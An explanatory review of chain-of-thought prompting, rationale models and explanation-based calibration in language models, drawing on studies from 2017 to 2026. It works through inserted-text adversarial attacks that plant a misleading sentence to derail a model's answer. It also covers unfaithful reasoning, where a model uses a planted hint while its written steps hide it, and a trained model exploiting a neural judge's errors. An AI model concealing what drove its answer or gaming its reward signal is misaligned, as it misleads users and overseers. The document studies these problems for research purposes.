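# Explanations as a means to better reasoning, resistance to attack and calibrated trust in language models

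## What explanations are and the three things they are used for

A language model is a computer program that estimates how probable each possible next word is after any stretch of text. It writes by using those estimates to pick one word after another, which lets it answer questions, classify documents and solve mathematical problems. An answer alone gives the reader little idea of the reasons for it, so researchers have built models that also supply an explanation, which is text that a model writes or selects to give those reasons.

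Explanations were at first a means of understanding models, and they still serve that purpose. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, starts from people such as fact-checkers, who want to know how a model reached a verdict before they rely on it. But explanations can also have uses beyond understanding. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Usable XAI*, complained that researchers had paid too little attention to using explanations once they had them, and the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) treats improving a model with explanations separately from understanding it.

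Three papers each examined one of these uses, partly building on older work. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang et al., 2022) sought to raise accuracy by having models write out their steps before answering. *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (Chen, He et al., 2022) tested whether first selecting the relevant part of the input defends a model against planted text. *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (Ye and Durrett, 2022) explored how the explanation that comes with an answer can help in judging how much to trust that answer.

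### Prompting, and the kinds of explanation

People usually get a language model to perform a task by fine-tuning or prompting it. Fine-tuning trains the model further, which changes its parameters. Prompting leaves the parameters unchanged. The user puts instructions or a few worked examples into the input (the prompt), and the model continues the pattern. Prompting with worked examples is called few-shot prompting.

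An ordinary example in a prompt consists of a question and its answer. For instance, if Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each, how many does he have? The answer is 11. Wei and colleagues add to each example the steps that lead to the answer, in this case that 2 cans of 3 make 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. A model prompted with such examples tends to write out its own steps when it answers a new question.

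Explanations come in several forms. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, reviewed 65 datasets of explanations by people and sorted them largely by how freely the annotators could write. The most restricted form is the extractive rationale, a subset of the input's own words or sentences. If a film review contains the phrase "extraordinarily horrendous", those two words can serve as the rationale for labelling it negative. A rationale should be compact, and it should be sufficient, meaning that the label follows from the selected words alone. Some researchers also want it to be comprehensive, meaning that it includes all the evidence for the label. "Extraordinarily horrendous" is not comprehensive if the reviewer also refuses to "waste any more words" on the film. Many authors prefer the term "highlight" because "rationale" suggests a human-like intention behind the selection.

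A free-text explanation is in the model's own words. The standard examples come from *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), which collected explanations for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In one example, the first sentence describes an adult holding a stick and the second describes an adult walking away empty-handed. The explanation for "contradiction" is that holding a stick requires hands. Neither sentence states this, so selecting words from the input could not have produced the explanation.

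A chain of thought is a series of intermediate reasoning steps that a model writes before its final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model works out that the third side is the square root of 25 + 144, which is 13, and then that 5 + 12 + 13 = 30. A chain of thought has the same form as other free text but comes before the answer. Reasoning models are language models that developers have trained, usually by reinforcement learning (training by reward), to write long chains of thought without any worked examples in the prompt.

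The same arithmetic can also follow the answer as a justification: "30 cm, because the third side is 13 cm." Wei and colleagues chose the term "chain of thought" partly to distinguish reasoning written before the answer from the explanations in earlier work, which typically came after it.

### Which comes first

We write *x* for the input, *z* for the explanation and *y* for the answer. In the explain-then-predict order, the model first draws an explanation from p(z | x), the probability of each explanation given the input, and then an answer from p(y | x, z). The triangle steps that end in "30 cm" follow this order. In the predict-then-explain order, the model draws the answer from p(y | x) and then an explanation from p(z | x, y). That explanation cannot change the answer, which the model has already drawn. Ye and Durrett note that explanations in the prompt's worked examples can still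 affect the answer.

In some explain-then-predict systems, such as those using a chain of thought, the answering step receives both the input and the explanation. In others, it receives only the explanation, so p(y | x, z) reduces to p(y | z). The survey *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024) reserves "explain-then-predict" for the second kind and classifies chains of thought as "predict-and-explain". Ye and Durrett use "explain-then-predict" more broadly, for any system that generates the explanation before the answer.

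Camburu and colleagues built early models of both kinds. Their predict-then-explain model labelled 83.96% of test pairs correctly, and when they graded its explanations for those pairs by hand, 34.68% were right. Their basic explain-then-predict model, which chose the label from the generated explanation alone, labelled only 81.59% correctly, but 49.8% of its explanations were right. A version with an attention mechanism (a component that weights the words of the input) raised the explanation score to 64.27%. Explaining first does not account for all of that gain, because the researchers had tuned the predict-then-explain model for its labels and the other two for their explanations. The experiment also showed a weakness of answering from the explanation alone. "A woman is a person" can support "implies" for one pair of sentences and "contradicts" for another, so a component that never receives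 the sentences cannot determine the label.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what actually produced the answer, and plausible to the extent that it convinces a person. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insisted on distinguishing the two, and the triangle example shows why. Suppose the prompt also contains a false hint, 5 + 12 + 13 = 32. Barez and colleagues point out that a model may copy the hint into its last step and answer 32 cm without mentioning where the figure came from. The steps before that sum look like ordinary geometry, so the explanation is plausible, but it is unfaithful because it omits the hint that determined the answer.

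Nobody can inspect faithfulness directly, so researchers rely on tests. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a simple test, which is whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. An observer who has read the steps about the third side would expect the answer 24 cm for legs of 6 and 8 cm. If steps like these regularly improve predictions, they contain information about the model. Barez and colleagues are stricter, requiring that each step matter to the conclusion, that the conclusion depend on the steps, that no important cause be missing, and that the reasoning be sound.

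This distinction is easy to overlook in practice. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, and found that about 21.7% relied on the chain being a true account of the model's computation for their method or safety case.

An unfaithful explanation can still be useful. Jacovi and Goldberg invented a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. The highlights reveal nothing about how the system decides, but its users would do better with them, because the sensible-looking highlights go with the correct answers. So a gain in users' performance is no evidence that an explanation is faithful.

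### Adversarial inputs and calibration

An adversarial input is designed to make a model go wrong. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) introduced the type that matters most here, the inserted-text attack, in which the attacker adds a sentence that should not change the right answer but may mislead the model. In one example, the question was which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the answer in the passage was John Elway. After the researchers added a sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", the model answered Jeff Dean.

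The attack is valid only if a person would still give the original answer, so Jia and Liang tested people too. One planted sentence, chosen at random, lowered people's scores by 3.4 points on F1, a 100-point measure of word overlap between the given and the correct answer. The four models they studied most closely lost roughly 30 to 34 points on the same attack. Jia and Liang call these models too stable because they treated a sentence that shares words with the question as though it answered the question.

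Calibration is agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every p between 0 and 1, the answers it gives with confidence p have a probability p of being right. For example, of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 each, 80 should be correct (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*). Expected calibration error is the common measure of how far a model falls from this ideal. It groups predictions by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the group's size. Suppose a model gives 50 answers at 0.9 and gets 40 right, then gives 50 at 0.6 and gets 30 right. The gaps are 0.1 and 0, so the expected calibration error is 0.05.

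Good calibration does not by itself show which answers are wrong. A model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone choose between two of its answers.

### One question, three uses

An example from Chen and colleagues can illustrate all three uses. The question is where Super Bowl 50 took place. According to the passage, the teams played on February 7, 2016, at Levi's Stadium. An attacker adds the sentence "The Champ Bowl 40 took place in Chicago." The right answer is still Levi's Stadium, but a full-context model, which predicts from the whole input, might answer Chicago because the wording of the planted sentence is closer to the question than that of the real evidence.

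In the first case, a model writes out its steps before answering. It might write that the question concerns Super Bowl 50, that the venue for that game was Levi's Stadium, and that the Champ Bowl 40 is a different event. These steps become part of the text from which the model computes its answer, and they make "Levi's Stadium" the likely continuation. The model itself uses the explanation, and no person needs to read it. However, the planted sentence stays in the input, and a model that confuses the two events in its steps will probably carry the confusion into its answer.

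A rationale model has a rationalizer, which selects text, and a predictor, which answers from the selected text alone. The rationalizer gives each sentence a 1 to keep it or a 0 to remove it. If the Levi's Stadium sentence gets a 1 and the Champ Bowl sentence a 0, the word "Chicago" never reaches the predictor, which is the consumer here. The defense therefore depends on correct selection. If both sentences get a 1, the attack remains in place. If the real evidence gets a 0 and the planted sentence a 1, the predictor is worse off than a model given the full context, because it no longer has the right answer. The design guarantees that the answer is based on the selected text, but it doesn't explain why the rationalizer selected that text.

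The remaining use is to check an answer after the model has given it, and here even a flawed explanation can help. Suppose the model answers "Chicago, because Super Bowl 50 took place in Chicago." Ye and Durrett would examine this explanation for factuality and consistency. An explanation is factual if it is grounded in the given input. This one isn't, because no sentence in the passage places Super Bowl 50 in Chicago. It is consistent, however, because it entails the answer. The explanation "because the Champ Bowl 40 took place in Chicago" would be factual but inconsistent, since it appears in the passage but doesn't establish where Super Bowl 50 took place. Either defect gives the checker, which may be a program or a user, a reason to doubt the answer.

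The comparison has to be careful. Every word of "Super Bowl 50 took place in Chicago" occurs somewhere in the attacked passage, so a program that only looked for the words would miss the error. Factuality in this sense is also relative to the input. If the passage itself contained a false statement about Super Bowl 50, an explanation that repeated it would still count as factual.

### Adjusting the model's confidence and informing a person's trust

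A checking program and a human reader use an explanation differently, so judging an answer by its explanation is two tasks.

Ye and Durrett worked on the first. They scored how well explanations matched the input and used the scores to adjust the predictions of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. They did not study users' trust, and they mention users mainly to warn that fluent, convincing explanations "may deceive users into believing the system's responses". Their results are therefore evidence about whether explanations can improve a model's confidence scores, but not about whether explanations help people to trust wisely.

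The second task is to help a person decide when to accept an answer. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means accepting correct answers and rejecting wrong ones. The typical failure is overreliance, as when a reader accepts "Chicago" because the reason given for it sounds good. A better confidence score may not help that reader, who usually never sees it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compares models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in those answers. The models' confidence was taken from the probabilities they assigned. Participants saw only the models' text and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The paper calls the difference the calibration gap. When participants read the models' default explanations, they tended to overestimate how often the models were right.

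## Writing out the steps before answering

Chain-of-thought prompting relies on the explain-then-predict order to raise accuracy. In its original form it requires no training.

### How the prompt works

Wei and colleagues added a chain of thought between the question and the answer in each worked example, as in the one about Roger's tennis balls. They then gave a model a new question, about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more. The model answered 27 when the worked examples in the prompt contained only questions and answers. When they also included chains of thought, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and gave the correct answer, 9.

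A model that answers at once has to get from the question straight to "9", while one that writes its steps only has to work out 23 − 20 first, then add 6 to the "3" already in the text. Longer problems also get more steps, and therefore more computation.

One author wrote eight examples by hand and did not tune their wording. The researchers used these eight for four of the five sets of mathematical word problems. The fifth set, AQuA, is multiple-choice, so they used four examples from its training data instead. They ran these prompts on five families of models, without fine-tuning any of them: OpenAI's GPT-3 and Codex, and Google's LaMDA, PaLM and UL2.

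### The scores of 2022

GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems that take two to eight calculation steps. The table shows the percentage of these problems that some of the models solved.

| Model | Parameters | Direct answer | With chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| UL2 | 20 billion | 4.1 | 4.4 |
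| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |
| Codex | not given | 19.7 | 63.1 |

The previous best score on GSM8K, 55%, had required a GPT-3 fine-tuned for the task and a second model trained to rank its solutions. The largest PaLM beat that score with eight examples in a prompt. By September 2024, according to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the leading models did so well on GSM8K that the benchmark no longer distinguished between them.

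Wei and colleagues concluded that writing out the steps helps only once a model has around 100 billion parameters. The threshold is less sharp in their figures, where the method tripled PaLM's score at 62 billion. Below 10 billion, writing the steps hurt most models. The small models wrote fluent but illogical steps and often failed to reach a final answer.

To study the effect of model size, the researchers read 45 wrong solutions by the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. They attributed 20 to misunderstanding the problem, 18 to a missing step and 7 to other causes. The largest PaLM corrected many errors in each category. One problem was to find how many 6-inch pieces someone can cut from 4 feet of wire. The smaller model multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, while the larger one converted 4 feet to 48 inches, divided by 6 and answered 8.

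The gain also depended on how many steps a problem needed. On the one-step problems in MAWPS, a collection of easier word problems, the largest PaLM scored 94.1% with or without a chain. On the collection's multi-step problems, the chain raised its score from 42.2% to 94.7%.

Results on commonsense questions were less consistent. The largest PaLM model's accuracy rose from 68.6% to 77.8% on StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require several facts (would a pear sink in water?), and from 80.5% to 95.4% on judging whether a sentence about sports is plausible. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, PaLM gained less than 2 points, while the largest GPT-3 lost 6 and Codex lost more than 4.

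Wei and colleagues call the symbolic tasks "toy tasks" because the examples already spell out the whole procedure and the model only has to repeat it with new inputs. In one task, the model had to join the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Amy Brown" becomes "yn". The largest PaLM's accuracy rose from 7.6% with direct answering to about 99% when it wrote out the steps. The examples contained only two-word names, but writing out the steps also let the model solve 94.8% of three-word names and 63.0% of four-word names, while direct answering failed on both.

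### Testing simpler explanations

Something other than the reasoning in the steps might explain why they help. Wei and colleagues tested three such explanations, each with its own prompt. The scores below are for the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA on GSM8K, where it scored 6.5% when answering directly and 14.3% with the full chain.

The first test examined whether the steps help only because they put the right equation into the text. The examples gave an equation and no words before the answer, and LaMDA scored 5.4%. For example, in a problem about ping pong, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes and 25% more in the next 20. Asked for an equation alone, LaMDA wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25, using the minutes where it needed the points. With a full chain, it first worked out that 25% more than 4 is 5, then added the two scores to get 9. Equations alone did help on easier problems, where the equation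 follows directly from the wording. LaMDA's score on MAWPS rose from 43.2% to 50.1%, compared with 57.9% for the full chain.

Another possibility is that any extra text helps, because it gives the model more computation before it answers. To test this, the second prompt replaced the steps with a row of dots, one for each character in the equation. The score was 6.4%, about the same as with no steps. Extra length alone therefore did not help these models as they were, but a model might be able to learn to use such filler, a question that later experiments examined.

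Finally, worked examples might simply help the model access relevant knowledge, wherever they put the reasoning. The third prompt put the reasoning after the answer, where it could not influence the answer, and the model scored 6.1%. Accuracy in this experiment therefore improved with explain-then-predict but not with predict-then-explain.

The style of the examples mattered less than their presence. Two other authors wrote chains for the same eight questions, and LaMDA scored 15.5% and 17.6% with them. With chains by crowd workers who had no background in machine learning, it scored about 12.6%. Wording could still matter a great deal on particular tasks. When asked whether a coin was still heads up after several people may have flipped it, LaMDA scored 99.6% with one author's chains and 71.4% with another's.

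### Are the written steps correct?

A model can reach a right answer through wrong steps, so Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's chains of thought that ended in a right answer on GSM8K and 50 that ended in a wrong one. Nearly all of the chains with right answers were logically and mathematically sound. Two reached the right answer by coincidence according to the main text, but only one did according to the appendix. In that one, a third of 36 penguins go swimming and another third go into a cave. The model calculated that each third is 12 penguins and gave 12 as its answer without working out how many remained.

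Of the 50 wrong answers, 8% had only an arithmetic error, 16% had a wrong number in an otherwise correct argument, and 22% lacked a single step, so 46% came from chains that were almost right. The other 54% had serious errors, mostly in understanding the question. A calculator would therefore have corrected only a few of these answers, and adding one raised LaMDA's score from 14.3% to 17.8%.

This check provides little evidence about other kinds of task. As Wei and colleagues point out, a model is unlikely to arrive at the number 540 by luck, but it can easily guess the right one of two or five options after bad reasoning. The check also tests only whether the steps are correct, not whether they are faithful.

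### Voting over several chains

In these experiments the model always took the most probable next word, which produced one chain per question. A single mistake in that chain can make the answer wrong. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had the model write many chains for the same question, choosing words with some randomness, and took the most common final answer. They called this method self-consistency.

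In their example, the model must work out how far Henry rides between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. The most probable chain subtracts 20 from 60, leaves out the last 15 miles and answers 40. Of the randomly sampled chains, one computes 60 − 20 − 15 = 25, and another places the second stop at mile 45 and computes 45 − 20 = 25. If five chains end in 25, 40, 25, 45 and 25, the final answer is 25, with three votes.

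In symbols, if chain *i* of *m* ends in the answer aᵢ, the method returns the answer *a* that maximizes Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a), where 1(…) is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Only the final answers count, so two chains that reach 25 by different steps add two votes for 25.

Voting works when wrong answers are spread across many options. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. A single chain is right 40% of the time, but a vote over many chains will almost always be right. If one wrong answer instead comes up 45% of the time, the vote will almost always be wrong, and a single chain would be the better choice. Wang and colleagues accordingly hypothesize that correct chains agree on their final answer more than incorrect ones do.

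Sampling several chains of reasoning and taking the most common answer worked well for the models of 2022. With 40 chains per question, the largest PaLM rose from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, and Codex from 60.1% to 78.0%. Most of the gain came from the first five or ten chains. Weighting each vote by the chain's probability, adjusted for length, gave PaLM 74.1%, no better than a plain count, because the model assigned about the same probability to right and wrong chains.

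Voting also helped on some tasks where a single chain lowered accuracy. Ye and Durrett had found mixed effects on accuracy when models explained their answers to questions about texts. On e-SNLI, the largest PaLM model scored 85.8% when it answered directly, 81.0% with one chain and 88.4% with a vote among several chains. The comparison favors the vote, however, because the direct answer got only one attempt.

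More recent evidence suggests that the hypothesis has become weaker. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compares models with reasoning on and off, and measures how often two wrong answers to the same question match. They matched more often with reasoning on in all ten comparisons, a result that would occur by chance about once in a thousand times. A model that reasons at length may make fewer mistakes, but it tends to repeat the ones it makes, and a vote cannot correct an error that most of the chains share.

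### Training on chains that reach the right answer

Fine-tuning a model on chains of thought can make the habit permanent, but it takes thousands of chains, which are expensive for people to write. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, had the model write them. Their method needs a large set of questions with known answers and only a handful of worked examples. It repeats four steps:

1. The model writes a chain and an answer for every question, with the worked examples in its prompt.
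2. A program keeps the chains that end in the right answer and discards the others.
3. For each question that the model got wrong, the prompt supplies the right answer as a hint, and the model writes a chain that leads to it.
4. The researchers fine-tune the original model on all the successful chains, with the hints removed, and start again with the resulting model.

Without the third step, the loop stalls once the model solves no new questions, because the model learns nothing from its failures. The paper calls this step "rationalization", a term unrelated to the rationalizer that selects text in a rationale model. In the notation of the previous section, the step draws an explanation from p(z | x, y), as in predict-then-explain, and then trains the model as though the explanation had come from p(z | x), without access to the answer.

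Zelikman and colleagues applied the loop to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model in the size range where Wei and colleagues had found that chains of thought hurt performance. On CommonsenseQA, GPT-J scored 36.6% with a chain-of-thought prompt and 60.0% after fine-tuning on answers alone. With STaR it scored 68.8% without the hints and 72.5% with them, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3 about 30 times its size. On GSM8K, it reached only 10.7% with STaR, compared with 5.8% after fine-tuning on answers alone, and the hints made almost no difference.

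The loop approximates a form of reinforcement learning. Suppose the model earns a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. To raise the expected reward J, training should change the parameters in the direction

∇J = Σᵢ E[1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) · ∇ log p(ẑᵢ, ŷᵢ | xᵢ)],

where ẑᵢ and ŷᵢ are the chain and the answer that the model writes for question xᵢ, yᵢ is the right answer, and E is the average over the model's possible outputs. Each right answer makes its chain more probable. Each wrong answer contributes zero, which is the same as discarding it in step 2.

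The reward depends only on the answer, which is also the method's weakness. A random guess on CommonsenseQA is right one time in five, so some chains with bad reasoning pass the filter. On yes-or-no questions, half of the guesses would pass. When the researchers sampled more varied chains to get more training data, more chains reached the right answer by wrong reasoning, and the trained models got worse. The method also works only if the model does better than chance at the start. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not begin to improve this way even on addition.

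### Reasoning models

In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason in a chain of thought. OpenAI described the training only in outline but reported that accuracy rose steadily with more training and with more time to think on each question. On the 2024 AIME, a US competition for strong high-school mathematicians, o1 solved 74% of the problems, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model. Choosing the most common of 64 answers to each problem raised o1's score to 83%. In blind comparisons, people preferred an early version of o1 to GPT-4o by a large margin for data analysis, programming and mathematics, but they did not prefer it for some language tasks.

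DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) described its training method in detail. The researchers started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a large model not yet trained to follow instructions, and asked it to write its reasoning and then its answer between separate markers. A program checked each answer against the known solution or, for code, ran it against test cases. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to proper use of the markers, and did not assess the reasoning. The researchers avoided using a neural network as the judge because the model being trained could learn to exploit the judge's errors.

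For each question, the model wrote 16 outputs. The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares each output with the other 15 by computing an advantage,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

where rᵢ is the reward of output *i*. Take only the reward for correctness, and suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right output has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the first kind more probable and the second kind less probable, within limits that prevent the model from changing too much at once. STaR throws its failures away, whereas this method also learns from them. But if all 16 answers are wrong, no output is better than the others, and the correctness reward has nothing to teach.

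Over 10,400 training steps, the model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% with voting. Its responses grew from hundreds of words to thousands. It began to check its work and try other approaches, and at one point in training it suddenly used the word "wait" much more often. The reinforcement learning included no examples of this behavior, but the base model had already seen a great deal of mathematical text and worked reasoning. DeepSeek-AI offers this as a reason why the model's first attempts were good enough to build on.

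The model was prompted to reason from the start of training, so the rise from 15.6% to 77.9% shows how much better its written steps became at reaching the answer, not the difference between writing steps and writing none.

The chains did not become easier to read. This first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, mixed English and Chinese within a single chain. For the released version, DeepSeek-R1, the researchers first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of readable examples, which lowered the AIME score to 59.0%. More reinforcement learning and fine-tuning then raised it to 79.8%. One added reward, for keeping to a single language, made the chains more readable but slightly lowered performance.

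The team also used R1's reasoning to train several much smaller models, which reasoned better than the ordinary instruction-trained versions of the same models. The threshold of 100 billion parameters therefore resulted from how developers trained models in 2022. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the size a model needs for chain of thought keeps shrinking as developers fine-tune models for it.

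### Which tasks gain

Most of the famous results on chain-of-thought prompting come from mathematics. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) examined whether it also helps on other tasks. They reviewed 4,642 papers from three conferences in 2024 and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompts with direct answers, in 1,218 comparisons. The average gain was 14.2 points for symbolic tasks, 12.3 for mathematics and 6.9 for logic. In all the other categories together, accuracy was 56.8% with chain-of-thought prompting and 56.1% without it.

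The researchers call a problem "symbolic" if it has a natural and generally accepted formal system behind it, as "12 × 4" does. The question of where on a river you could catch water in an upright cup on a sunny day is not symbolic, because there is no agreed formal way to work out that the answer is a waterfall.

They then ran their own tests with 14 models and 20 datasets and found the same pattern. Gains reached 66.9 points on GSM8K, but commonsense questions and reading comprehension showed little or no difference. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, as much as 95% of the total gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's output. The equals sign is an imperfect guide to when to ask for steps, because it may appear only after the model has written them.

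To find out why mathematics is different, Sprague and colleagues separated planning a solution from carrying it out. In one problem, Courtney's estimate of 48 people is 20% too high. The plan is a short program that divides 48 by 1.2, and carrying it out gives 40. The model always wrote the plan, then either gave the answer at once, worked through the plan in writing, or handed it to a program such as a Python interpreter. Most of the gain came from working through the plan in writing and little from having the plan, while the outside program did better still in most settings. The researchers call chain of thought a "poor (but universal) approximation" of such programs. On this evidence, written steps help mainly by storing intermediate results.

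Some models did improve outside mathematics and formal logic, with statistically significant gains in 59 of the 182 pairings of a model with a dataset. Nearly half of those gains were on MMLU and its harder successor, where mathematical questions explain most of the improvement. But 10 of the 14 models also improved on StrategyQA, and 6 improved on MuSR, which includes murder mysteries with long chains of clues. Both datasets were designed to require several steps. The other gains were scattered across models and datasets, and the researchers found nothing that would predict them.

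### Models that write the steps unasked

Getting a model to reason has become steadily easier. In 2022 it took eight handwritten examples. The same year, as *Agentic Large Language Models* recounts, Kojima and colleagues found that the sentence "Let's think step by step" was often enough, though usually less effective than examples written for the task. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the largest PaLM got 43.0% on GSM8K with that sentence and 56.5% with the examples. Current models reason step by step without being asked, because developers have trained them on large amounts of such text. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) therefore examines whether the old prompts now interfere with models that already have their own way of working. Worked examples in the prompt consistently lowered DeepSeek-R1's performance, and its developers advise users simply to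 state the problem.

The prompt has lost most of its value, but writing out the steps may still help. To measure how much, researchers have to stop the model from writing them, which has become difficult. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 published comparisons and found that in 16 of them nothing prevented the model from reasoning in its supposedly direct answer. When told to show no working, the 29 open-weight models it tested still wrote long answers a third of the time.

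Asking a model for a direct answer without forcing one makes the gain from chain of thought look smaller than it is. For the most accurate of the 36 models in the study, the gain was 2.7 points over a requested direct answer and 16.0 points over a forced one. The choice between these two comparisons also changed which model appeared to gain more in about one in five pairs. Sprague and colleagues had taken some care over this problem by checking that the answer came early in the output when they asked for it directly.

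Some models have a switch for reasoning, but it does not always turn reasoning off completely. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) reports that with reasoning off, such models still write longer answers than models trained only to follow instructions, and still use some of the phrases typical of reflection. A small difference between "on" and "off" can therefore mean either that the steps are of little use or that the model still wrote some of them with reasoning off. According to Ariel and colleagues, users can no longer switch reasoning off at all in the flagship models.

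With that caution, the recent comparisons mostly agree with the earlier pattern that steps help when a problem has several parts that depend on one another. *Reasoning Primitives in Hybrid and Non-Hybrid LLMs* (2026) compared versions of models trained to reason with versions trained only to follow instructions, on five tasks that require recalling facts or keeping track of a changing situation. The reasoning versions did consistently better, often by a wide margin. *Benchmarking Chinese Commonsense Reasoning with a Multi-hop Reasoning Perspective* (2025) tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models on commonsense questions that combine several facts and on the single facts behind them. Reasoning clearly improved the combined answers but made little difference to the single facts. So whether a task benefits seems to depend on the number of dependent steps at least as much as on the subject.

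Writing out the steps helps little when a model can already do the task without them. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on the letters of a text, Google's Gemma 4 did equally well with and without reasoning on four tasks it had nearly mastered, and a Qwen model got worse at recognizing palindromes when it reasoned.

Results are most mixed on tasks that involve predicting or understanding people. In *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), models judged exam questions. Reasoning raised their accuracy from 43.5% to 46.9% when they had to tell which question better separates strong students from weak ones, but lowered it from 47.9% to 40.2% when they had to guess which wrong option students choose most often. The paper suggests that a quick impression of what looks tempting may work better for the second task than careful analysis. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compares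 reasoning models with ordinary models from the same series on theory of mind, which means working out what other people believe or want. The reasoning models did better on one benchmark, worse in every pairing on another, and worse in most pairings on a third.

People usually take "you may have tea or coffee" to mean that they may choose either, although standard logic does not support the inference. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) found that reasoning models tend to follow formal logic where it differs from everyday reasoning, while ordinary models with a chain-of-thought prompt often came closer to everyday reasoning. Instructions could push the reasoning models further toward formal logic, but had only a limited effect in the other direction. Training on problems with one provable answer may be part of the reason these models favor formal logic.

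Writing out steps also takes time, whether or not it helps. When *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) had three models predict how individual people would answer a survey, reasoning changed accuracy by at most 2 percentage points, though the best correlation between predictions and real answers rose from 0.504 to 0.590. With reasoning, each prediction took 3 to 21 times as long.

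## What the written steps contribute to the answer

Written steps might raise accuracy because of their content, or because they let the model do more computation before it answers. If the gain comes from the extra computation, a chain of thought could improve an answer without reliably showing how the model reached it.

### A fixed amount of work per token

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens at the same time, and the processing of each token can draw on earlier ones. A longer input doesn't add layers. If one step needs the result of another, the model has to compute that result in a lower layer, so the number of layers limits how many dependent steps the model can complete before it produces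 the next token.

Writing out the steps gets around this limit. Each token the model writes goes back in at the first layer, so the next pass can start from a finished result. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes this as an increase in the model's "effective depth", which grows in proportion to the length of the chain.

Suppose that five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and the model must give their order after a list of moves. The first move swaps the cups in positions 1 and 2, the second takes the last cup to the front, and the third swaps positions 2 and 5. A model that writes its steps produces

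ABCDE → BACDE → EBACD → EDACB.

If sᵢ is the order after move *i* and gᵢ is the move, each step computes sᵢ = gᵢ(sᵢ₋₁). The model needs only the last order it wrote and the next move, however long the list is.

A model that answers immediately has to process all the moves within its layers. It could merge neighboring moves in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and repeat until one result is left. This takes about ten rounds for 1,000 moves. But longer lists need more rounds, and the number of layers is fixed. Complexity theorists widely believe that no method can keep the number of rounds from growing with the list.

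In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on this kind of problem. Without written steps, the models were right about 20% of the time, the rate expected from guessing among five positions. With steps, they did well. A third group of models learned to predict the same intermediate results during training but never received them back as input, and these also failed. The extra information in training was therefore not enough, and the models also needed to read their own intermediate results.

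### What the theorems prove

The theory compares transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. NC¹ allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the input length but limits each gate to two inputs. The cup problem belongs to NC¹, and if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, as most theorists expect, it lies outside TC⁰.

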